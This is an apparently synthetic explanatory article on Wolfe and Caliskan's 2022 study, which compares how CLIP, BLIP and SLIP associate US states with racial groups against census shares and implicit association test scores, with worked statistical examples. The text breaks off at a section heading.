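# Do image-text models reflect census demographics or national racial stereotypes? Comparing state-level correlations with census figures and implicit association test scores

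## Image-text models, census figures and the implicit association test

An image-text model is an AI system that learns from captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar internal representations. People use these models to search photo collections with ordinary phrases, sort pictures into categories that weren't set in advance, and guide image generators. Because the captions mostly come from the web, the models also learn associations between words and groups of people. For example, a model given a set of portraits and the phrase "a photo of someone who lives in Mississippi" might rank the portraits of Black people highest. It could do so because it learned a fact about the state's population, which is slightly under 40% Black, the largest share of any state. It could also produce the same ranking because it learned a stereotype about Mississippi that people across the country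 share, and that might well persist even if the population changed.

*American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compares three models' rankings for each state with census figures and with residents' average scores on a test of implicit racial bias. The models, the census figures, the bias test and the correlation coefficient all have properties that limit what a match can show.

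### How a model compares a phrase with a face

Later image-text models followed the design of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, so a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first tried training the system to predict the words of each caption, then found it several times more efficient to train it to pick which caption belonged to which picture. A batch of N pictures and their N captions allows N × N pairings, of which only N occur in the data. Training raises the similarity of those N pairs and lowers the similarity of the other N² − N, so the method is called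 contrastive. Three pictures, for example, give three true pairs and six false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared 32,768 true pairings with more than a billion false ones.

The similarity in question is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

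cos(t, f) = (t · f) / (|t| × |f|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the phrase about Mississippi has the embedding (2, 1, 2), face A has (1, 2, 2) and face B has (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3, because the squares of its entries add up to 9. For the phrase and face A, the products of the entries are 2, 2 and 4, which sum to 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 3 × 3, gives a cosine similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. For the phrase and face B, the products are 4, −2 and 2, which sum to 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the model ranks A above B. The association depends only on the directions of the embeddings, and no entry has an assigned meaning such as "Black" or "Southern".

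During training, another formula turns similarities into probabilities. It divides each similarity by a small number, the temperature (0.07 at the start of CLIP's training), raises *e* to the result, and divides that by the total for all the candidates. If A and B were the only pictures in the batch, the phrase would belong to A with a probability of about 0.998. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true match. If the phrase came with A, the loss is close to zero and almost nothing changes. If it came with B, the loss is about 6.3, and the training step adjusts both encoders to bring the phrase nearer to B. CLIP also does the calculation in the other direction, choosing among captions for each picture, and averages the two losses.

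This procedure does not depend on whether a caption is true or typical. If captions that contain "Mississippi" accompany pictures of Black people more often than other captions do, moving the representations of the word and those pictures closer together lowers the loss. This holds whether the pattern comes from who lives in the state, who gets photographed there, or what the caption writers had in mind.

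### CLIP, BLIP and SLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. It searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The cap on pairs per query kept common words from crowding out rare ones, but it also means that the dataset is not a straightforward sample of the web, let alone of the US population. OpenAI has not released the dataset, as Wolfe and Caliskan point out, so outsiders cannot count the faces that appear next to each state's name.

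Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) trained SLIP, a much smaller model, on 15 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the part of a public collection of 100 million that had English titles or descriptions. They kept CLIP's matching task and added a second task, without text, in which the image encoder must produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same picture.

BLIP's training set, with 129 million images, lies between the other two in size. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, combined 14 million images, some with captions written by paid annotators, with 115 million from LAION, an open collection of web images. Alongside the contrastive task, BLIP learns to judge whether a picture and text match and to write captions. Li, Li and colleagues also used an earlier version of the model to clean the data, generating a new caption for each web image and filtering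 out texts that did not seem to fit. In one of their examples, the web text placed a scene "in front of a house door in Reichenfels, Austria", while the generated caption was "a potted plant sitting on top of a pile of rocks". The generated caption describes the picture better but omits the place name, which is a material change to the data for anyone studying what a model associates with places.

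The three models differ in their sources and training tasks as well as in the amount of data, so differences between their results cannot be attributed to quantity alone. Newer systems have long overtaken all three, although *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, still presents BLIP as a canonical example of a model that both matches and generates.

### The faces and the population figures

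The portraits in the comparison come from the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 high-resolution photographs that psychologists use to study race. The sitters are male and female volunteers who identified themselves as Asian, Black, Latina/o or White. They all face the camera against a white background, and every face fills the same area of the frame. Some also posed with happy, angry or fearful expressions, but Wolfe and Caliskan used only the neutral portraits.

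This uniformity removes most of the clues in an ordinary snapshot, such as scenery, clothing or a flag on a porch, leaving little besides the face. Everyone in the database was recruited in the United States, so a model that treats some of these people as foreign is relying on something other than where they were recruited. But there is no correct answer to which state a particular face belongs to. The model's output is meaningful only in aggregate, as an image share, which is the percentage of the faces it ranks highest for a state that belong to a given group.

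The natural counterpart is the census share, the percentage of the state's residents who belong to that group. The US Census Bureau counts the whole population every ten years and publishes annual estimates in between, updating the last count by adding births and arrivals and subtracting deaths and departures. The 2022 comparison uses estimates for 2019, so "census figures" is a slightly loose name for them, but they are still far more reliable than anything else in the comparison. The Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, so a resident can count as both Hispanic and White, or Hispanic and Black, while the face database puts each person in a single category. Anyone comparing the two has to decide which category to use for such residents.

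### The race IAT, block by block

The implicit association test (IAT) is a timed sorting task. As Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, explain its logic, people sort faster when the answer relies on a strong mental link than when it relies on a weak one. In the race version, faces and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the person presses a left or a right key to classify each as quickly and accurately as possible. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard sequence of seven blocks. Applied to race, one version of it runs as follows:

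| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 | 20 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 4 | 40 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 5 | 40 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |
| 7 | 40 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |

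Participants learn the keys in blocks 1 and 2. In blocks 3 and 4, faces and words alternate, and White faces share a key with good words. Block 5 swaps the keys for White and Black faces. It is longer than the other practice blocks because the habit from the first half would otherwise slow people down in the second and distort the result. Blocks 6 and 7 repeat the combined task with Black faces and good words on the same key. Half the participants do the two combinations in the opposite order.

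The D score condenses response times from the four combined blocks into one number. The scoring discards responses slower than 10 seconds and excludes anyone who took less than 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of their responses, since at that speed they are probably just hitting keys. It replaces the time for each wrong answer with the block's average for correct answers plus 600 milliseconds. It then subtracts the average time in block 3 from the average in block 6 and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the response times in those two blocks together. It does the same for blocks 4 and 7, and the D score is the average of the two results. For example, if someone averages 780 milliseconds in block 3 and 930 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300, the first result is 0.50. If they average 700 in block 4 and 800 in block 7, with a standard deviation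 of 250, the second is 0.40, and their D score is 0.45. A positive score means that the person was faster when White faces were paired with good words, and a negative score means the reverse.

Slow responders tend to show larger gaps in raw milliseconds whatever their associations, so the older scoring method gave them artificially extreme results. The D score nearly eliminates this problem by dividing each person's gap by their own standard deviation.

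Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend taking "implicit" to mean only that the test measures associations indirectly, without asking participants what they think of Black and White people. Indirect measurement does not establish that the associations are unconscious. The same article gives the average test-retest reliability of IAT measures as 0.50, where 1 would mean that people's scores kept exactly the same relative positions from one sitting to the next. That is too low to judge an individual from a single test, but averages over thousands of people are more reliable because much of the random error cancels out.

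The state figures come from Project Implicit, a nonprofit whose public website has collected more than forty million completed IATs. A state's bias score is the mean race-IAT score of its White test takers or, where stated, its Black test takers. Test takers choose to take part and do not represent the population, and psychologists disagree over whether the state average describes the residents or the place they live in.

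### What r and R² measure

With an image share, a census share and a bias score for every state, the remaining step is to see whether they rise and fall together. The usual tool is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Wolfe and Caliskan write it as ρ. Here are five imaginary states, with invented figures for the Black share of residents, the Black share of top-ranked faces, and the average score of White test takers:

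| State | Census share (%) | Image share (%) | State bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 0.34 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0.36 |
| C | 15 | 40 | 0.40 |
| D | 30 | 35 | 0.40 |
| E | 40 | 55 | 0.45 |

The average census share is 20 and the average image share is 35. Each state contributes the product of its differences from these two averages. State E is 20 points above both, so it contributes 400. State C is 5 points below one and 5 above the other, so it contributes −25. The five products add up to 675. Dividing this total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(850 × 750) ≈ 798, puts it on a fixed scale and gives r ≈ 0.85.

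R² measures the proportion of the variation in image share that census share accounts for. The straight line that best predicts image share is 19.1 + 0.79 × census share. The squared distances of the image shares from their average add up to 750, and their squared distances from the line's predictions add up to 214, so R² = 1 − 214/750, or about 0.71. With a single predictor, R² equals r squared. Unlike r, R² extends to regressions with several variables, so it can summarize the fit for all the racial groups in one figure.

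r can be high even when the image shares are far from the census figures. In every one of the five states the image share exceeds the census share, by 15 points on average, and in state A it is five times too high. Adding 15 points to every image share, or doubling them all, would leave r unchanged, because r measures only whether states with higher values on one measure also have higher values on the other, and how close the relationship is to a straight line. For the same reason, a long-running dispute about the IAT's zero point doesn't affect the correlations. Some critics hold that the race test's neutral point lies well above zero, so that the standard scoring exaggerates how many people favor White faces, a claim that Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues reject. Moving the zero point would shift every state's average by the same amount and change no correlation.

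### Checking against a fact and checking against an attitude

Validating a measure means comparing it with an outside standard, or criterion. Census shares are a factual criterion because they don't depend on people's views about race. They are also in the same unit as image shares, so the size and direction of an error can be calculated. For example, an image share of 55 percent Black for a state that is 40 percent Black is 15 points too high. If image shares closely matched census shares in level as well as in how they rank the states, that would justify using the model to make rough estimates of each state's racial makeup.

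State bias scores are a psychological criterion, so an average of 0.45 among a state's White test takers does not imply a correct image share for that state. A match would mean that the model's associations vary from state to state along with the speed at which people pair faces and words, but it would not by itself establish why. Comparisons with population figures and with psychological measures both have precedents in work on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, much as image-text models do. Wolfe and Caliskan cite two examples. Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan compared the gender associations of occupation names with the proportion of women in those jobs, and Kenneth Joseph and Jonathan Morgan compared word associations with surveys of people's beliefs.

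The census figures can stand for the fact about Mississippi in the opening question, but IAT scores are at most indirect evidence of the stereotype. Project Implicit's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes an attitude, which links a group to an evaluation such as good or bad, from a stereotype, which links a group to a characteristic. The race IAT measures an attitude, and it contains no question about Mississippi or any other place. A state's score also comes from the people who live there, while the stereotype at issue would be one that the whole country shares.

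The two criteria may also be correlated with each other. In the invented table, image share correlates with census share at 0.85 and with the bias score at 0.95, but census share also correlates with the bias score at 0.93. A model that had learned only each state's demographics could therefore match the bias scores closely too, so the higher correlation with the bias score doesn't by itself show that the model reflects stereotypes.

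## The 2022 experiment on the states

The state comparison is the first of three experiments in Wolfe and Caliskan's paper. It partly serves as groundwork for the other two, which test whether the models associate being American more with White people than with other groups. Several of those tests use phrases that begin "a photo of someone who". There is no record of the right answer for a topic like patriotism, but the census records each state's population, so a close match with it gives some reason to trust such phrases elsewhere. Wolfe and Caliskan also wanted to know whether the racial group a model associates with a state predicts the biases of the White and Black people who live there.

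### From a state's name to an image share

The face database holds unequal numbers of portraits from its four groups, so a model that ranked all 597 would return the larger groups more often even if it had no associations with any state. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore drew 108 portraits at random from each group, for a total of 432. The smallest group presumably has only 108. They compared these portraits with the phrase "a photo of someone who lives in [STATE]", which follows a template that CLIP's developers suggested and SLIP's developers kept.

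Wolfe and Caliskan then calculated the cosine similarity between the phrase and each of the 432 portraits, sorted the portraits from most to least similar, and counted how many of the top 108 belonged to each group. Since each group had 108 portraits, a single group could fill the whole list and have an image share of 100 percent. They repeated the draw 1,000 times for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, then averaged the counts.

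For an invented state called Jefferson, three of the thousand draws might look like this. The averages here use only those three.

| | Asian | Black | Latina/o | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 18 | 46 | 17 | 27 |
| Draw 2 | 17 | 44 | 18 | 29 |
| Draw 3 | 19 | 45 | 16 | 28 |
| Average count | 18 | 45 | 17 | 28 |
| Image share (%) | 16.7 | 41.7 | 15.7 | 25.9 |
| Census share (%) | 3 | 30 | 7 | 58 |

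The other 2 percent of Jefferson's residents belong to groups that the face database doesn't cover. Jefferson and the other 50 places each contribute one point to each of four correlations. In the correlation for Black faces, Jefferson's point pairs its image share of 41.7 with its census share of 30.

The counts vary between draws only because each draw leaves out different portraits; the model always gives the same similarity for the same phrase and portrait. Averaging over 1,000 draws removes this variation, but it can't correct for who volunteered for the database. If the Black volunteers happened to look more like the people whom CLIP associates with one region than with another, the average would still reflect that. Repeating the draws takes little computation, because each model needs only 597 × 51 = 30,447 similarities, which a program can reuse in every draw.

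A model with no racial associations would put about 27 faces from each group in the top 108, so a neutral image share is about 25 percent, whatever the state's population. Jefferson's White image share of 25.9 percent is almost exactly neutral, although 58 percent of its residents are White. Its Asian image share of 16.7 percent is more than five times the census share, even though the model associates the state with Asian people less than would be expected by chance. Such gaps between image shares and census shares don't necessarily lower the correlation between them.

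Ranking also discards some information, because the first face counts as much as the 108th and the 109th doesn't count at all, however small the difference in similarity. The four image shares must add up to 100%, so a larger share of Black faces in a state means a smaller share for at least one other group. A model's four correlations are therefore not independent results.

### How closely the image shares followed the census

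For every model and every group, states with a larger census share also tended to have a larger image share:

| Model | Image-text pairs in training | Asian (r) | Black (r) | Latina/o (r) | White (r) | All four groups (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| BLIP | 129 million | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| SLIP | 15 million | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

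CLIP's correlation of 0.90 for Black faces is the highest in the table. Squaring it gives 0.81, so a straight line based on the census would account for about four-fifths of the variation in CLIP's Black image shares, compared with less than a fifth for SLIP. CLIP has the highest correlation for every group, but the gaps between models vary by group. For Latina/o faces, BLIP and SLIP have nearly the same correlation.

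Wolfe and Caliskan obtained the last column by fitting a regression to all four groups together. They don't say which shares predict which, or how they reduced four outcomes to a single R². The four squared correlations average 0.68 for CLIP, 0.46 for BLIP and 0.24 for SLIP, somewhat lower than the figures in the table. This difference would be expected if the regression used all four census shares to predict each image share, since a state's Black share may help predict how many White faces the model returns.

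Even the weakest correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. Wolfe and Caliskan report a p-value for each correlation, which is the probability of finding one at least that strong if image shares and census shares were unrelated. The reported p-values are below 0.01 for SLIP's Black and Asian faces and below 10⁻¹⁹ for CLIP's Black faces. Some of the printed limits seem to be orders of magnitude rather than upper bounds. For example, a correlation of 0.58 across 51 places has a p-value of about 0.000008, but the paper gives it as below 0.000001. This difference doesn't matter in practice, because chance is an implausible explanation at either value under the usual assumptions of the test.

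The order of the models matches the amount of data they were trained on, as Wolfe and Caliskan point out. They had expected CLIP to reflect society best, because the only SLIP model available to them was trained on 15 million pairs. SLIP's design doesn't obviously explain its result, since it performs better than CLIP's when both are trained on those same 15 million pairs. SLIP's data came from a Flickr collection of about 100 million items, of which a little over 11 million are pictures of people. If the English-language part has a similar proportion, SLIP's training data included fewer than two million pictures of people from anywhere in the world, and its associations with 51 American places had to come from the pictures whose captions mentioned one. Quantity may not be the only explanation, because BLIP's generated captions can omit place names, which could have weakened its links between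 places and faces at any size of dataset.

Each group's share of the faces followed the census pattern across states more closely than it matched the census percentages. Asian and Black faces generally appeared more often than the census figures would suggest, and White faces less often. A pool with equal numbers from each group pushes the results in this direction, since Asian residents make up less than 25 percent of the population in every state except Hawaii. Wolfe and Caliskan took the mismatch as a sign that the link between "American" and "White" in their other experiments doesn't simply follow from White people being the largest group, and that attitudes about identity must also play a part.

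Wolfe and Caliskan don't make clear whether the White census share includes Hispanic residents who also identify as White. Including them would change the figure considerably in California or New Mexico. The question matters much less for the Black share, the one they later compared with the IAT.

### The scores of White and Black test takers

The bias scores cover eight years of tests on Project Implicit's website. Wolfe and Caliskan cite *Documenting bias from 2007–2015*, an unpublished 2020 manuscript by the psychologist Kate Ratliff, Nicole Lofaro and colleagues. Ratliff directed Project Implicit from 2015 to 2020, so the manuscript comes from people who knew the data well, but it doesn't seem to have been peer-reviewed by a journal. Ratliff's curriculum vitae (2024) doesn't list it among her publications or papers under review.

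Some of the national results are public in *Pervasiveness and Correlates of Implicit Bias*, a set of slides by Ratliff. The slides give figures from a 2021 work by Ratliff, Lofaro and colleagues, which is probably a later version of the same manuscript. That work covers 2,219,014 race IATs. Among White participants, 73 percent had scores that leaned toward White people, 16 percent showed no clear leaning and 11 percent leaned toward Black people. Black participants were more evenly split, with 41 percent leaning toward White people, 25 percent showing no clear leaning and 34 percent leaning toward Black people. A higher score for a Black test taker therefore means a stronger leaning toward White people, not toward their own group.

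Rae (2014), in *Diversity and Implicit Race Bias in the United States*, calculated state averages from nearly 1.1 million tests on the same website, again keeping White and Black respondents separate. The groups must be kept separate because a combined state average would fall as the proportion of Black test takers rose, even if each group's associations were the same in every state. An individual D score can range from −2 to +2.

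Wolfe and Caliskan compared these averages with one quantity from the models, the Black image share. They reported the following correlations:

| Black share of each state according to | Correlation with White test takers' scores | Correlation with Black test takers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's top-ranked faces | 0.64 | −0.55 |
| BLIP's top-ranked faces | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| SLIP's top-ranked faces | not reported | not reported |
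| Census | 0.60 | not reported |

In states for which CLIP and BLIP returned more Black faces, White test takers tended to have higher pro-White scores and Black test takers lower ones, so each group's scores shifted toward its own race. Despite the negative correlation for Black test takers, their average scores in those states could still be above zero, which would indicate a preference for White people.

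The census figures show the same tendency for White test takers, but slightly less strongly than the image shares do. The image shares' correlation is stronger by 0.04 with CLIP and 0.09 with BLIP, and whether differences this small are meaningful with 51 places is a separate statistical question. CLIP's Black image shares correlate much more strongly with the census than BLIP's do (0.90 against 0.70), but BLIP's correlate more strongly with White test takers' scores. For Black test takers' scores, CLIP again has the stronger correlation.

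The paper doesn't give the correlation between census shares and Black test takers' scores, so readers can't tell whether the models match that group's scores better than the census does as well. SLIP's correlation with White test takers' scores is also missing, and it would have been informative because SLIP matches the census so poorly. A correlation of 0.6 or more would have made knowledge of the population a less likely explanation for the match, whereas a much weaker one would have been consistent with the idea that a model matches the bias scores only as far as it has learned the demographics. Wolfe and Caliskan report no p-values for the IAT correlations either, though with 51 places all five would pass the conventional 0.05 threshold.

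The sources also come from different years. The tests date from 2007 to 2015, the census estimates from 2019, and the pictures in the Flickr collection from 2002 to 2014. The difference in years probably has little effect on the correlations, because the racial makeup of most states changes slowly relative to that of other states.

### What Wolfe and Caliskan concluded

The researchers concluded from the census comparison that the models associate states with the groups that live in them, and that the association is strongest in the model trained on the most data. They also described a "possible link", based on the IAT comparison, between how strongly a model associates a region with Black people and how biased the region's White residents are.

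Wolfe and Caliskan explain the link using prototypicality, the extent to which people treat a group as the standard example of a wider category. In a study by the psychologists Felix Danbold and Yuen Huo, White Americans who feared that their group would stop being the standard example of an American were less supportive of diversity. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that where a state has a national or even international reputation as a Black state, White people's position as the default is under threat and White residents' biases are stronger.

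This reasoning needs a measure of a state's reputation separate from its population, and Wolfe and Caliskan use the models for this. A census share describes who lives in Mississippi. CLIP learned from captions written by people across the country and abroad, most of whom have presumably never lived there, so its image share could reflect what outsiders associate with the state. In the caption to their maps, Wolfe and Caliskan describe the models' output as "national racial associations captured by AI" and stress that the IAT scores correlate more strongly with that output than with the census. They don't claim to have shown that reputation causes bias, and they generally word the IAT results cautiously ("suggests" and "possible").

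### Unreported counts and stated limits

Wolfe and Caliskan show the results for individual states only in three maps, one each for the Black census share, CLIP's Black image share and White test takers' IAT scores. The first two maps use the same color scale, from 0 to 65 percent. No state's population was more than 40 percent Black in 2019, and the District of Columbia's was below 50 percent, so the scale presumably extends to 65 percent to fit CLIP's image shares. The color scale on the IAT map runs from the lowest state average to the highest. This makes the regional pattern easy to see, but the states would look just as different if their averages were nearly the same.

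The paper doesn't list the counts by state, so readers can't use it to recalculate the correlations, look for states with an unusually large influence, or check how much the correlations depend on the District of Columbia. Wolfe and Caliskan do name a public code repository. Researchers can also regenerate the counts, because all three models and the face database are available to them.

The paper reports the correlation between CLIP's image shares and White test takers' scores as both 0.63 and 0.64, and SLIP's R² as both 0.33 and 0.34. These differences are small enough to be rounding. The paper also gives the phrase about the states in two slightly different wordings.

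The limitations that Wolfe and Caliskan state apply to the whole paper, and none concerns the IAT data or the small number of states. They didn't examine the training data thoroughly, and for CLIP they couldn't, because OpenAI hasn't released it. They suggested that others study public collections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) has since done so for the collection that supplied most of BLIP's training images, auditing it for bias and examining how that bias carries over to models. Wolfe and Caliskan also tested only English-language models, because they were studying an American bias, and left open whether multilingual models would show similar biases.

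The wording of the prompt is the limitation that most directly affects the state rankings. Wolfe and Caliskan used a template recommended by the models' developers, but they acknowledge that different prompts will sometimes produce different associations. Ambiguous state names could also affect the results. Georgia is also a country, Washington is also a city and a president, and "New York" in a caption usually refers to the city, whose population differs considerably from that of the rest of the state.

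## The view that the models have learned the population

CLIP's Black image shares correlated with the census at 0.90, even though confusing the state of Georgia with the country should weaken the match. On the population view, this correlation suggests that the models learned who lives in each state. They could have learned this from the pictures people upload of their neighbors, classmates and local politicians. Other things being equal, more of the people in those pictures will be Black in a state with more Black residents. The captions don't have to mention race, because a place name is enough to link the pictures to the state.

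The match also improves with the amount of training data, which is weak evidence that the models are in effect estimating real demographics from a sample of pictures. A few thousand captioned portraits from Idaho would give a better estimate of the state's demographics than a few dozen. But three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and CLIP, BLIP and SLIP also differ in their data sources and training tasks. More data would also make a model reproduce a stereotype more faithfully if the captions contained stereotypes.

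### Jobs, names and official statistics

Earlier work on text also supports the population view. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used word embeddings trained on about 840 billion words from the web to score 50 job titles by how strongly they were associated with women. A job's score is its average cosine similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "sister", minus its average similarity to eight male words, divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen similarities. The scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of each job in 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jesse, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*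 (2017) is the final version of the paper, and Wolfe and Caliskan quote its correlation for jobs as 0.88. Aylin Caliskan, who published the 2016 version as Caliskan-Islam, is also a co-author of the 2022 paper on the states.

In the same embeddings, typically European American names were also closer to pleasant words than typically African American names were, much as in people's IAT results. One set of embeddings can therefore contain both accurate information about employment and a racial prejudice. In the state experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan treated the match with the census partly as a reason to trust similar phrases on other topics, but a model's accuracy on one factual question doesn't show that its other associations are factual.

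*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reported a weaker match, with a correlation of 0.57 between word associations and official UK employment figures for 62 occupations.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, went further back in time. They used one set of embeddings trained on Google News and nine historical sets, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on books and other American texts. For each job title, they measured how much closer it lay to words for women than to words for men, then compared the result with women's share of the job. For ethnic groups they used common surnames in place of gendered words. They report r², so the last four rows of the table give its square root:

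| Study | What the embeddings associate | Official figures | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 50 jobs with women | US, 2015 | 0.90 |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 50 first names with women | US, 1990 | 0.84 |
| *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* | 62 jobs with men or women | UK | 0.57 |
| Garg and colleagues | Jobs with women, Google News | US, 2015 | 0.71 |
| Garg and colleagues | Jobs with women, each decade | US, 1910–1990 | at least 0.35 |
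| Garg and colleagues | Jobs with Hispanic surnames | US, 2010 | 0.53 |
| Garg and colleagues | Jobs with Asian surnames | US, 2010 | 0.25 |

The results for gender are much stronger than those for ethnicity. Garg and colleagues couldn't test Black Americans because Black and White Americans share too many surnames. Their work therefore has no counterpart to the highest correlation in the state experiment, which was for Black faces.

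The historical sets show change over time, which a single correlation can't. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, job titles moved closer to words for women on average, while women's share of those jobs rose. A stereotype that formed early in the century and never changed would not have produced that movement, although one that changed slowly to match the workforce might have.

Garg and colleagues also had online workers rate how stereotypically male or female each job seemed. These ratings fitted the Google News embeddings better than the employment figures did, with an r² of 0.66 against 0.45 for the same jobs. They then calculated how far the embeddings and the ratings each differed from what a job's share of women would predict. These differences correlated at 0.81, so the embeddings and the raters tended to depart from the employment figures in the same direction. In a 2017 preprint with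 the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues put both predictors into one regression, and only the ratings remained significant. At least for gender and jobs, then, embeddings can correlate strongly with official statistics and even more strongly with stereotypes. However, the raters presumably knew something about who does which job, so their ratings are not a pure measure of stereotype.

### What a balanced pool does to the percentages

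Wolfe and Caliskan rejected a simple version of the population view because the models generally returned too many Asian and Black faces and too few White ones. In the paper's introduction, they also listed Latina/o people as over-represented and attributed the mismatch to biases in how people describe the world.

The experiment's design weakens this inference considerably. A program that ignored the state's name and shuffled the portraits would give every group an image share of about 25 percent. Compared with 2019 census estimates, it would over-represent Asian people in 50 of the 51 places, Latina/o people in 45 and Black people in 44. It would under-represent non-Hispanic White people everywhere except Hawaii. A program with no associations would therefore produce roughly the pattern that Wolfe and Caliskan describe.

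The models clearly did better than shuffling, since their image shares followed the census from state to state. But a mixture of accurate information and chance would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of each list follows the census exactly and the other half is random. For a state that is 4 percent Asian, 30 percent Black, 6 percent Latina/o and 60 percent White, the image shares would be 14.5, 27.5, 15.5 and 42.5 percent. Each group's share moves halfway from its census figure to 25 percent, so small groups gain and large ones lose. Across the states, each group's image share would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with its census share. A model that had learned only the population could therefore show the same mismatch that Wolfe and Caliskan counted against the population view.

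But the balanced pool can't explain everything. A mixture of chance and the census always falls between 25 percent and the census share, so a state that is 38 percent Black could not have a Black image share above 38 percent. Judging by the color scale on Wolfe and Caliskan's maps, CLIP's Black image share reached about 65 percent in at least one state, far above any state's census share. If it did, something else must have raised it.

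The captions may have exaggerated the differences between states, which would favor one of the rival explanations. But ranking can also produce high shares. Contrastive training rewards a model for matching a caption with pictures that appear with it more often than with captions in general. In the ideal case, a face's similarity to a state's name would therefore depend on its racial group's share of the pictures from that state, divided by the group's share of all the pictures.

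Suppose all the pictures came from the United States and matched its population perfectly. Black people make up about 38 percent of Mississippi's residents and 13 percent of the country's, a ratio of 2.9. For non-Hispanic White people, the figures are about 56 and 60 percent, a ratio of 0.9. The Black portraits would therefore rank first, even though most residents of Mississippi are White. If nothing else about a face mattered, Black portraits would fill all 108 places, and a model with perfect information about the state would have a Black image share of 100 percent.

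In practice, faces within each group vary, so the groups overlap. Suppose each group's similarities to the state's name follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the Black portraits score one standard deviation higher on average than each of the other groups. They would then make up 51 percent of the list, or 63 percent if the gap were one and a half standard deviations. These percentages depend on how well the state's name separates the groups, which is different from how many members of each group live there.

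An image share of 65 percent does not prove that CLIP exaggerates a state's Black population, because image shares are not estimates of population shares. Despite Wolfe and Caliskan's objection, a weaker version of the population view could still be true. The models may have learned which states have relatively more Black, Asian, Latina/o or White residents without learning the percentages. Wolfe and Caliskan's broader conclusion about who counts as American rests mainly on their other experiments, which don't compare image shares with the census.

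### A perfect correlation with the wrong percentages

Correlation is a good test of this reduced claim because it ignores level and scale. The next table shows Black image shares from three invented models for five invented states. One model doubles every census share, one moves every share halfway to 25 percent, and one makes small errors in both directions.

| State | Census share (%) | Doubled (%) | Halfway to 25 (%) | Small errors (%) |
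|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4 | 8 | 14.5 | 8 |
| W | 10 | 20 | 17.5 | 6 |
| X | 16 | 32 | 20.5 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 60 | 27.5 | 26 |
| Z | 40 | 80 | 32.5 | 40 |
| **Correlation with census** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| **Average error (points)** | | 20 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| **Slope** | | 2 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The doubled shares correlate perfectly with the census but are off by 20 points on average. The model with small errors has the lowest correlation but the best calibration, meaning its figures are closest to the true values on average.

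The slope is the number of points the image share rises for each additional point of census share. A slope of 2 means that the model exaggerates the differences between states, and a slope of 0.5 means that it flattens them. The intercept is the image share that the fitted line predicts for a census share of zero, and it helps to show whether the model generally produces too many or too few images of a group. Wolfe and Caliskan report neither slopes nor intercepts, so CLIP's correlation of 0.90 for Black faces is compatible with exaggeration, flattening or neither.

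Some audits of AI systems separate the two kinds of error. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four large language models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, then compared the workers' race and gender with labor statistics. They used the intercept to measure a shift that affects a group across occupations, and the slope to measure how far a model exaggerates existing differences between jobs. They measured the shift at the group's median share so that it would not depend on an unrealistic job with no members of the group.

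The study found that, on average, the models' written profiles underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. The models also exaggerated differences between jobs, so much that nearly all housekeepers were Hispanic. A correlation alone would not have revealed a uniform shift of any size. These figures describe written profiles rather than faces, so they can't be carried over to CLIP, but the same two measurements would apply to image shares.

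Garg and colleagues' historical embeddings also got the level wrong, placing even jobs with equal numbers of men and women closer to words for men. The embeddings still tracked differences between jobs in the share of women, and this relationship was similar from decade to decade.

### Four linked shares and two sets of categories
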